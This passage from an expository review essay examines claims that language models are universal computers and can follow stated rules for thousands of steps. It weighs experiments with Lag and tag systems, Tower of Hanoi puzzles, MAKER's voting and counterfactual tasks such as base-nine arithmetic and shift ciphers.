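Pratt's point about combining parts does apply. A model and a queue are universal together, and the queue alone is not, but this does not show that the model alone is universal. The authors can fairly reply that nobody expects a processor chip to be universal without separate memory. "Llama 4 is a general-purpose computer" should then be understood as a claim about a processor that still needs memory.

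*The Aaronson $25.00 Prize* quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, on the 2007 dispute. In the 1950s McCarthy had expected the smallest universal machine to reveal something about the nature of computation, but he was disappointed. As the machine gets simpler, more of the work tends to go into encoding its input.

### Untrained networks pass the same test

Schuurmans and colleagues ended a 2024 paper by conjecturing that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer, and that training only makes it understandable to people. They called this conjecture extreme. Lewandowski and colleagues set out to demonstrate it.

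A random network can't follow a written prompt, so the researchers left out *S* and searched for a suitable *E* instead. They trained a small network, the encoder, to assign a vector (a list of numbers) to each of the Lag system's symbols. The frozen random network takes the vectors for two symbols and produces a new vector. The software rounds the new vector to the nearest one in the encoder's list, called the codebook. A second trained network, the decoder, translates codebook vectors back into symbols. Training adjusted only the encoder and decoder, and continued until the output was correct for all 1,857 rules.

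The experiment used three kinds of frozen network: one with attention, a recurrent network that reads its input in order, and one that updates some of its own weights as it reads. With 30 random starting points and vectors of 64 numbers, every run succeeded within 20,000 rounds of training, and some needed only about 1,000. The induction proof then applies to these networks exactly as it does to Llama 4.

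These frozen networks are tiny compared with Llama 4 and have no vocabulary of words. They are randomly initialized networks of the kinds people use to build language models, so the phrase "randomly initialized language model" slightly overstates what they are.

| Demonstration | Rules checked | Where the rule table is | What the outside code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM, 2023 | 29 cases | In 15 prompts, one per state | Stores the tape, moves the head, selects the next prompt |
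| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 2,027 | In one prompt | Moves the window, appends symbols |
| Llama 4, 2026 | 1,857 | In one prompt | Moves the window, appends symbols |
| Random networks, 2026 | 1,857 | In the trained codebook | Moves the window, rounds each output and appends it |

### Does the trained encoder do the work?

The random network was fixed before any training, so it can't contain U15,2's rules. They must have entered through the codebook, which has plenty of room for them. Specifying one of 249 symbols takes about 8 bits, so the outputs of all 1,857 rules take roughly 15,000 bits, or less than 2 kilobytes. The codebook contains 249 × 64 = 15,936 numbers, each many bits long.

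The frozen network has to combine the symbols, because every rule depends on a pair and the encoder translates each symbol separately. The decoder can't combine them, since the software rounds the network's output to a codebook vector before the decoder receives it. The network mixes the two symbols' vectors in an arbitrary but fixed way, and training arranges the codebook so that the mixture for each pair lands closest to the right answer. This is much like the reservoir computing that explained the good scores of frozen random networks on images.

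It is unclear how capable a network must be to do the mixing. Lewandowski and colleagues found that each architecture fails below a certain size, but one setting controls both the network's size and the length of the codebook vectors, so either could explain the failures. A useful control would replace the network with a plain weighted sum of the two vectors. If that also passed, the result would have very little to do with language models.

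The philosopher Hilary Putnam took a more radical position in 1988, arguing that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. On this view, a rock that passes through four distinct physical states in a minute has run a machine that alternates between A and B, because we can call its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, under some description of its molecules. If a mapping can turn anything into a computer, it is hardly surprising that a trained mapping can turn a random network into one.

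David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also follow the computation's rules in situations that did not arise, such as when it starts in another state or receives another input. Putnam's labels describe only what one rock did during one minute. They don't determine what it would have done in those other situations.

The random networks pass Chalmers's test. The researchers fixed the codebook before any program ran, and it gives the right output for every pair of symbols that any program could produce. They also could not choose a separate label for each event, as Putnam could, because each symbol appears about 22 times in the 1,857 rules and one vector has to work in all of those places. Lewandowski and colleagues can also point out that every computer needs an encoding, since the voltages in a chip represent 0 and 1 only by convention. The encoder translates the input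 once, before the run, and the network's own rounded outputs then become its next inputs. A finite symbol-by-symbol translation like this could not carry out an unlimited computation.

The random network in its loop therefore computes. The claim that this ability is "intrinsic" to the network is harder to accept, because the rule table came from the codebook and the memory from the string.

### Programmability

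Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model more programmable but is not the source of its computing power. They define programmability as the ease of directing the model's behaviour. A trained model accepts instructions in English and a list of rules, while a random network needs a codebook trained specifically for it.

The first half of this conclusion is correct, but if random networks and 4-gram tables have the same computing power as Llama 4, computing power in this sense is a poor measure of what a model can do. Most of the differences that matter to people are in programmability, which comes from training.

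Programmability would be a more useful concept if it had a scale. Lewandowski and colleagues count instruction tuning, chain of thought and reinforcement learning as gains in programmability, and describe reasoning models as searching for better prompts on their own. Under such a broad definition, almost any improvement in a model would qualify. One could measure programmability by running an automated prompt search on the same tasks for several models and counting how many prompts it has to try for each model. The experiments contain some informal evidence of progress. Flan-U-PaLM, from 2022, had trouble with a single "else", while Llama 4, from 2025, could apply a list of 1,857 rules, but the two tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

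Llama 4 had every rule in its prompt, and the random networks' codebooks were trained on every rule, so neither kind of network had to go beyond the rules it was given. The experiments therefore don't show whether training on text, besides making a model programmable, also teaches it procedures that it can apply to new cases.

### Is every failure a failure of prompting?

In response to reports that language models cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes, Lewandowski and colleagues claim that such failures come from the prompt.

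The argument switches between two kinds of system. The universality proof covers a system that processes two symbols at a time and keeps its text in an external queue, but most of the failed tests used systems that read an ordinary, growing text. Qiao and colleagues showed that a standard transformer with fixed precision must eventually fail at arithmetic when it works in this second way, whatever its weights or prompt.

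Even where the proof applies, it does not imply that some prompt would get the user a correct answer in an ordinary reply. Suppose a model gives the wrong product of two large numbers. By the universality argument, the user could write a multiplication program for U15,2, encode the program and the numbers as Lag symbols, call the model as many times as necessary and decode the final string. The answer would be right, but the model would only have looked up pairs of symbols in a list, without being given the original question.

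The argument is also too broad, because it applies to the 4-gram model. If it were right, a 4-gram model's inability to plan a journey would be a failure of prompting as well.

Lewandowski and colleagues can fairly answer that they wrote "in principle" and acknowledged that a problem's complexity limits what people can elicit in practice. Their argument works against the claim that no system built around a language model could ever carry out a planning algorithm. A better prompt often helps, as their own search for Llama 4's prompt shows. But in 2023 Schuurmans could not find a prompt that fixed the trouble with "else", so he rewrote the simulated program to avoid needing an "else".

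A failed test shows what a model does with a particular prompt, loop and token limit, which are the conditions that matter in practice. Cui and colleagues recommend that theorists state explicit resource limits when they make claims about capability, and address whether a model can learn the solution.

### Cost, chance and retired models

These systems are too slow to run real programs. With a string of 100 symbols, a single right move of U15,2 takes 980,400 calls to the model, or about 27 hours at ten calls per second. The number of calls for a right move in the Lag system grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string of 1,000 symbols takes about a billion calls, or more than three years. Of U15,2's 29 moves, 14 are to the right. U15,2 is also itself a simulator, and needs many steps to imitate one step of a more convenient machine. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*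 (Li and Wang, 2025) describes simulations as impractical even if the computation for each step grows only in proportion to the memory used.

The requirement that a model always give the same reply is also hard to meet. A commercial service groups requests from many users, and the grouping can change how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this may change which one is chosen, even if random sampling is off. The induction proof assumes that this never causes a wrong reply, but if it caused one per million calls, the chance of completing a single right move on 100 symbols would be only about 38%.

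Finally, a proof that consists of checking a model's replies can be verified only while the model is available. Google never released Flan-U-PaLM to the public. Lewandowski and colleagues first obtained the 1,857-rule result with a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google retired that version, so other researchers could no longer check it. The team then repeated the work with Llama 4 because anyone can download and keep its weights. Extending the proof to any other model would require checking all 1,857 rules again, and probably finding a new prompt first.

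## Following given rules for thousands of steps

In the demonstration with Llama 4, outside code kept track of the model's place. Reading 4 is the claim that a trained model can do this itself and apply stated rules correctly for as many steps as they require. Researchers test this by giving the model the rules, so it doesn't have to discover them, and checking every step with an ordinary program.

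### The arithmetic of long runs

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*^*n*. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes 1,023 moves with ten discs.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 1,023 steps | Steps the model completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
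| 99% | 0.003% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). The number of steps that a model completes with probability *s* is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A benchmark of short questions would hardly distinguish a model that gets 99.9% of steps right from one that gets 99.99% right, but the second can run, on average, ten times as many steps before it makes an error. Scores on short tasks can therefore improve slowly even as models quickly become able to complete much longer tasks.

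People also use *p*^*n* to argue that language models must fail at long tasks. The argument assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. The first two are often false for real models, and engineers can make the third false by adding error correction.

### Tag systems, step by step

*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tag systems, the string-rewriting systems from which Lag systems derive. Its benchmark, TMBench, contains 100 systems that each have five symbols and delete two symbols per step. One system has the rules A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D.

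| Step | String | Reads | Appends | New string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAEEC | B | D | EECD |
| 2 | EECD | E | D | CDD |
| 3 | CDD | C | EEEDD | DEEEDD |
| 4 | DEEEDD | D | BC | EEDDBC |

The model writes the new string after each step, for up to 30 steps, and passes only if every string is correct. The table compares pass rates with scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Model | TMBench, all steps right (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
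|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 92.0 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 86 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82 | 52.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.88) between TMBench and an average of three reasoning benchmarks. But they calculated it from 12 selected models, leaving out o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which fit the pattern badly. A model that is good at competition mathematics can evidently still be bad at following five simple rules. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may have hurt some reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their final result.

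Wu and colleagues had the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, continue ten systems for up to 1,000 steps. It made an error in all ten, the earliest at step 16 and the latest at step 683. A 94% pass rate over 30 steps corresponds to one error in about 485 steps. If that rate had held, the chance of all ten runs failing by step 683 would have been only 6%, so errors probably became more frequent.

The later steps are harder, so this result doesn't clearly show that reading 4 fails. The rules append about three symbols on average and each step deletes two, so the string tends to grow, and the model has to copy all of it at every step. Wu and colleagues blame the errors on autoregressive decoding, which they say makes failure inevitable, but Qwenputer's error-free run of 18 million instructions is a counterexample.

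Gemini did equally well when the symbols were numerals, Greek letters or punctuation marks, so it was not relying on familiar letter sequences. It also handled rules that deleted up to nine symbols per step, but its accuracy declined from ten deletions onwards and was close to zero beyond 15, although the rule differed only in how far the model had to count.

### The A::B bet

A public bet in April 2024 turned on similar rules. Victor Taelin, a programmer, had claimed that GPT models would never solve a small rewriting puzzle he had invented. It has four tokens: A#, #A, B# and #B. When two neighbouring tokens have their # signs facing each other, they disappear if their letters match and swap places if they differ. For example:

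| Tokens | Rule to apply |
|---|---|
| A# B# #A #A | B# and #A face each other and differ, so they swap |
| A# #A B# #A | A# and #A face each other and match, so they disappear |
| B# #A | The two differ, so they swap |
| #A B# | No # signs face each other, so this is the answer |

Taelin offered $10,000 for a prompt that would let any model solve at least 90% of random 12-token problems without running code. Within days, a contestant won with a prompt for Claude 3 Opus, and Taelin admitted being wrong. The result refutes the claim that these models cannot follow rules they have never seen. But it is weak evidence about long runs, because a typical problem takes only a few rewrites. Even if each problem took ten, 99% accuracy on each rewrite would be enough to win.

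### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple set off a much larger dispute with their paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size and checked every move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 |
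| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *N* blocks | Roughly proportional to *N* |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a smaller model, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell as the size increased and then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight discs, which takes 255. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, though most had plenty of tokens left. Non-reasoning versions of the same models did as well or better on the smallest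 puzzles, fell behind on medium ones and collapsed at smaller sizes.

Most of these tests don't directly test reading 4, because the models had to find the solution and carry it out. But Shojaee and colleagues also ran a version of the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm in the prompt. This did not help, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the difficulty was not in finding a method.

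The standard algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi is harder to follow than it looks because it is recursive. To move ten discs to the third peg, the solver moves nine to the middle peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. Moving nine discs requires moving eight twice, and so on, so anyone following the algorithm by hand must keep track of up to ten nested tasks.

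A simpler method for solving the Tower of Hanoi requires almost no memory. Every other move takes the smallest disc to the next peg, always cycling in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disc where it is. A model that loses its place in the recursive algorithm might still be able to follow this one.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply is most clearly right about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the Apple team included such cases and marked the models wrong.

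Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room or had stopped early to keep their answers short. In one replication, a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. Lawsen's earlier draft had put the limit at six or seven discs by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at each step. In the revised version, Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapse before nine discs, well short of the 12-disc limit.

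Lawsen then asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Writing this program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but it is not evidence for reading 4, because a Lua interpreter would carry out the 32,767 moves. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also attributed the collapse to the experimental set-up and called it an "agentic gap".

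Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of their paper. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They also pointed out that most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

Their best argument is that the first wrong move came early, typically within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten discs and around move 40 of 255 with eight. A model that only stopped early would leave a list that was too short but correct up to that point. These lists contained illegal moves long before the models were short of space, so output limits cannot explain the main result.

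They also tested whether random sampling was to blame by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. The model then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles. With sampling, it had solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine discs. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but it does not refute the *p*^*n* argument, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still be wrong at one step in a hundred, and will make the same errors every time.

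However, the errors do not fit a constant *p*. If the error rate per move were constant, adding discs would not make the first error come earlier. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs, but only after more than 100 moves with ten. It also made only about four valid moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

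### Fewer moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer was the whole problem. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position that the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model that took turns did worse and had trouble even with four discs. The copies mostly made legal moves but often went back and forth without finishing.

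This experiment removes the need for a long answer but adds a different difficulty. The prompts were Apple's with small changes, so they did not include an algorithm, and a model given a half-solved tower has to work out what to do next from the position alone. The failures are therefore evidence about planning at least as much as about following rules.

On River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles require nearly 200 crossings, but the crossings repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution requires far fewer crossings but has no such pattern.

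Length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) lists two other properties that limit what a model can learn about a puzzle: how many moves are available at each point and how local each move's effect is.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the model receives *apple* (12), then *chair* (−5), then *river* (30), the correct totals are 12, 7 and 37.

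Sinha and colleagues found that all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, even the best of the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with constant 99% accuracy could complete 69 turns before that chance fell to about 50%. So accuracy was lower in later turns, although each turn still required only one lookup and one addition. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

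"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" considers whether accuracy falls over many turns because of the length of the text or the errors in it. To separate the two, it varies the fraction of the model's earlier answers that are wrong in the conversation history and measures accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect, so length was not much of a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the fraction of wrong answers rose.

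This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, is understandable in a system trained to continue text, because another faulty sum is a plausible continuation of a page of faulty sums. Errors are therefore not independent. An early slip raises the error rate for the rest of the run, so further errors are more likely than *p*^*n* implies.

Wrong answers earlier in the prompt still made larger models less accurate, but reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns from the prompt improved the accuracy of models that do not reason.

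In another test, the models received all the words at once and had to return only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could handle lists of no more than six words. For reasoning models, the table also gives the error rate that *p*^*n* would imply.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent constant error rate |
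|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's result is the best evidence here that trained models can carry out thousands of simple operations by themselves. But addition is an easy case because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. A model can add them in small groups and then combine the subtotals. This would be impossible with a tag system, where every step depends on the one before. All four models date from 2025 and have successors, so the figures don't show what the best models can do today.

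### Written procedures with up to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, May 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures in which each step names its inputs. A five-step procedure might be S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2, S5 = S4 / S2, S6 = S5 × S3, S7 = S6 − S4. If S1 is 6 and S2 is 3, the results are 9, 6, 2, 18 and 12. Average accuracy was 63% on five-step procedures and 20% on 95-step ones.

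That decline is much slower than *p*^*n* predicts. If 63% accuracy over five steps reflected a constant error rate, accuracy over 95 steps would be about 0.02%. The difference is probably because the average combines very different models and tasks. A few models that rarely fail on additions can keep the average up long after other models and tasks have reached zero. The average curve is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of any one model.

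Some steps also become much harder as a procedure continues. Repeated multiplication produced results of more than 190 digits, and accuracy on multiplication and division was 35 percentage points lower than on addition and subtraction. Using older results adds a difficulty unrelated to the size of the numbers. Average accuracy was 24 points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier than when they used only the most recent ones.

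The transcripts show that many failures had causes other than wrong sums. As procedures grew from five steps to 95, the share of responses with a readable answer fell by 25 percentage points, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Many models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained, and hardly any corrected an answer once they had given it.

Panda and colleagues tested some large recent models, such as Kimi K2.5 with 1.1 trillion weights, but no commercial frontier models. For the models they tested, the results count against reading 4, because skipped steps and missing answers are failures to follow the procedure, however hard the arithmetic is.

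### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported solving the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, and gave it no tools.

The MAKER system sends the model a new request for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Outside code copies both into the next prompt and discards everything else, so the model never receives a long history or its own past errors. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs increased, so the collapse in Apple's experiments is not an inevitable result of having more discs.

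At this scale, even an accurate model needs error correction. With 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of making a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it has *k* more votes than any other. In the simplest case, the right answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The two differ only in which answer has the *k* extra votes, so the odds of the right answer winning are *p*^*k* to (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its probability of winning is

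$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Required lead *k* | 99% accuracy per reply | 99.9% accuracy per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which required at least 3.1 million replies.

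The vote has to take place at every step, because a model with 99% accuracy per step that answered 1,000 steps at a time would get only one reply in 23,000 entirely right. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting over whole answers barely increased the length of task that models could complete.

Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. MAKER discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens contained errors, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding malformed replies, rather than repairing them, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A few moves were still unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had given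 a particular wrong answer more often than the right one at even one position, more votes would have made that error more certain.

### The model's achievement or the system's?

The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and the code stored the position and counted the votes. On its own, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have about an even chance of reaching move 693 without an error. By that measure, the other million moves depended on the system built around the model.

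But the outside code contained nothing specific to the Tower of Hanoi and did not check whether moves were legal. The model produced every move and every new position, whereas a Python program that solved the puzzle would have left it nothing to do. Meyerson and colleagues also point out that ordinary computers depend on error correction, because stored and transmitted bits sometimes flip. People do not usually treat error correction in memory chips as a reason to say that a computer cannot calculate.

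It is fairest to credit the model with the computation and the system with the reliability. The run is therefore good evidence for something close to reading 2, in which a trained model does the work of a program and a simple loop provides the memory. It does not support reading 4, which requires the model to keep track of its place and stay accurate by itself. The run also depends on the position of the 20 discs fitting in a short prompt and never getting longer, whereas the strings in TMBench can grow without limit.

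*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent that carries out each step with a second that checks it and a third that decides when to go back. The checker can detect a broken rule, whereas MAKER's vote can detect only disagreement. Accuracy at simulating Turing machines rose from 9% to 92%, and most of the improvement across the paper's benchmark came from repeated checking.

How much this division matters depends on the purpose. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* that the abilities of systems built with language models are more important than those of the models alone. Such systems can already solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program, which takes far less computation than having a model work out every move. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for the same reason a teacher might ban software from a calculus exam. The teacher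 already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

Brooker's view is sensible for someone who needs a task done. The ban on tools is necessary for reading 4, because otherwise the test would measure the interpreter. But the exam comparison goes too far when the algorithm is already in the prompt. A person who understands long division will still make slips in a thousand-digit problem, so errors in a long run are better evidence of unreliable execution than of a failure to understand.

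## Familiar tasks with the rules changed

A model that slips during a long run may still be following a general procedure, as in reading 5. High scores on ordinary questions can't confirm this, because the training text may contain the same questions and answers, a problem called contamination. To get around it, researchers keep the procedure that a familiar task requires but change a detail so that stored answers no longer work. The model's score should hardly change if it runs the procedure, but should collapse if it was repeating stored answers.

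In base ten, 27 + 65 is 92. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column gives 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, which is one nine and nothing left over, so the answer is 103. The steps are the ones children learn at school, but anyone who recites 92 is wrong, since base nine has no digit 9. The problem has to involve a carry, because a sum without one, such as 21 + 34, has the same answer in both bases.

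### GPT-4 under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed 11 such tasks and tested four models from early 2023 on them. (TMBench is by a different Wu.) The table gives the percentage scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 on seven of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score | Changed score | Understood the change |
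|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base ten | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out a program's result | Lists start at position 0 | Lists start at position 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Place three objects on a map | Normal compass | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
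| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Normal rules | One rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Name a note in a well-known melody | Usual key | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

The last column shows the results of a control. A model that overlooked the new rule would fail even if it had a general procedure for the task, so Wu and colleagues also asked a much easier question that depends on the same rule. For base nine, they asked for the next whole number after a given one (after 18 comes 20). GPT-4 got 90% of these right but fewer than 40% of the sums, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of the drop.

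Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability to judge openings from the altered position. On most of the other tasks, its score fell but stayed high enough to rule out pure recitation. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model.

GPT-4 also did better when the changed rule was a common one. It scored 74% in base 16 and 60% in base 8, both of which programmers use, but 57% in base 11 and 39% in base 9.

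All four models predate training that rewards long chains of thought, but such training doesn't remove the problem, at least in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports how two models trained by reinforcement learning did on questions whose premises contradict what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. In their chains of thought, the models tended to return to the familiar fact and drop the new premise.

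### Ciphers and probable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, *stay* becomes *uvca*, and decoding it means counting back two places. The method is the same for all 25 shifts, but people use some shifts far more than others. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that internet forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, and that tutorials use a shift of 1 or a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar supposedly used.

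In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode English sentences in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tested every possible shift, and the prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3. It decoded at least 50% with a shift of 13 and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts.

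The wrong answers were often fluent. GPT-4 decoded one sentence with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". The first four words of its answer have the right number of letters, so the model was using some information from the cipher and filling in the rest with plausible English.

Accuracy also depended on how plausible the right answer was, even when the shift stayed the same. McCoy and colleagues made three sets of sentences. The first came from a news site. For the second, they replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set into nonsense. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the nonsense. When it had to put a reversed list of words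 back in order, it scored 97% on the ordinary sentences and 53% on the nonsense.

Neither task involves probability, so a correct procedure would give the same accuracy on all three sets. McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes's rule, though they don't claim that the model literally calculates it:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{cipher})\propto P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

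Suppose the decoding favours the right sentence over a rival by 9 to 1. If both are equally common in text, the right one wins. If the rival is 100 times as common, the odds become 9 to 100 and the rival wins. Exact decoding would give the rival no support, so it would lose however common it was. Sensitivity to probable answers is therefore a sign that the model's procedure is noisy or incomplete, but not that it has no procedure.

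In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or second letter of each word. Rare rules lowered its performance again when the problems were harder. With improbable sentences, it decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12.

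Accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote longer chains of thought for the improbable ones. Prabhakar and colleagues had already found that models remain sensitive to probability when they write out the steps, because each step is itself text that the model predicts. The o1-preview results date from 2024, and several generations of reasoning models have followed.

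### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. It has been public since 2021, so contamination is a serious risk. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and a set in which each problem contains a remark that sounds relevant but is not.

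| Model | Original 100 (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two extra conditions (%) | Irrelevant remark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

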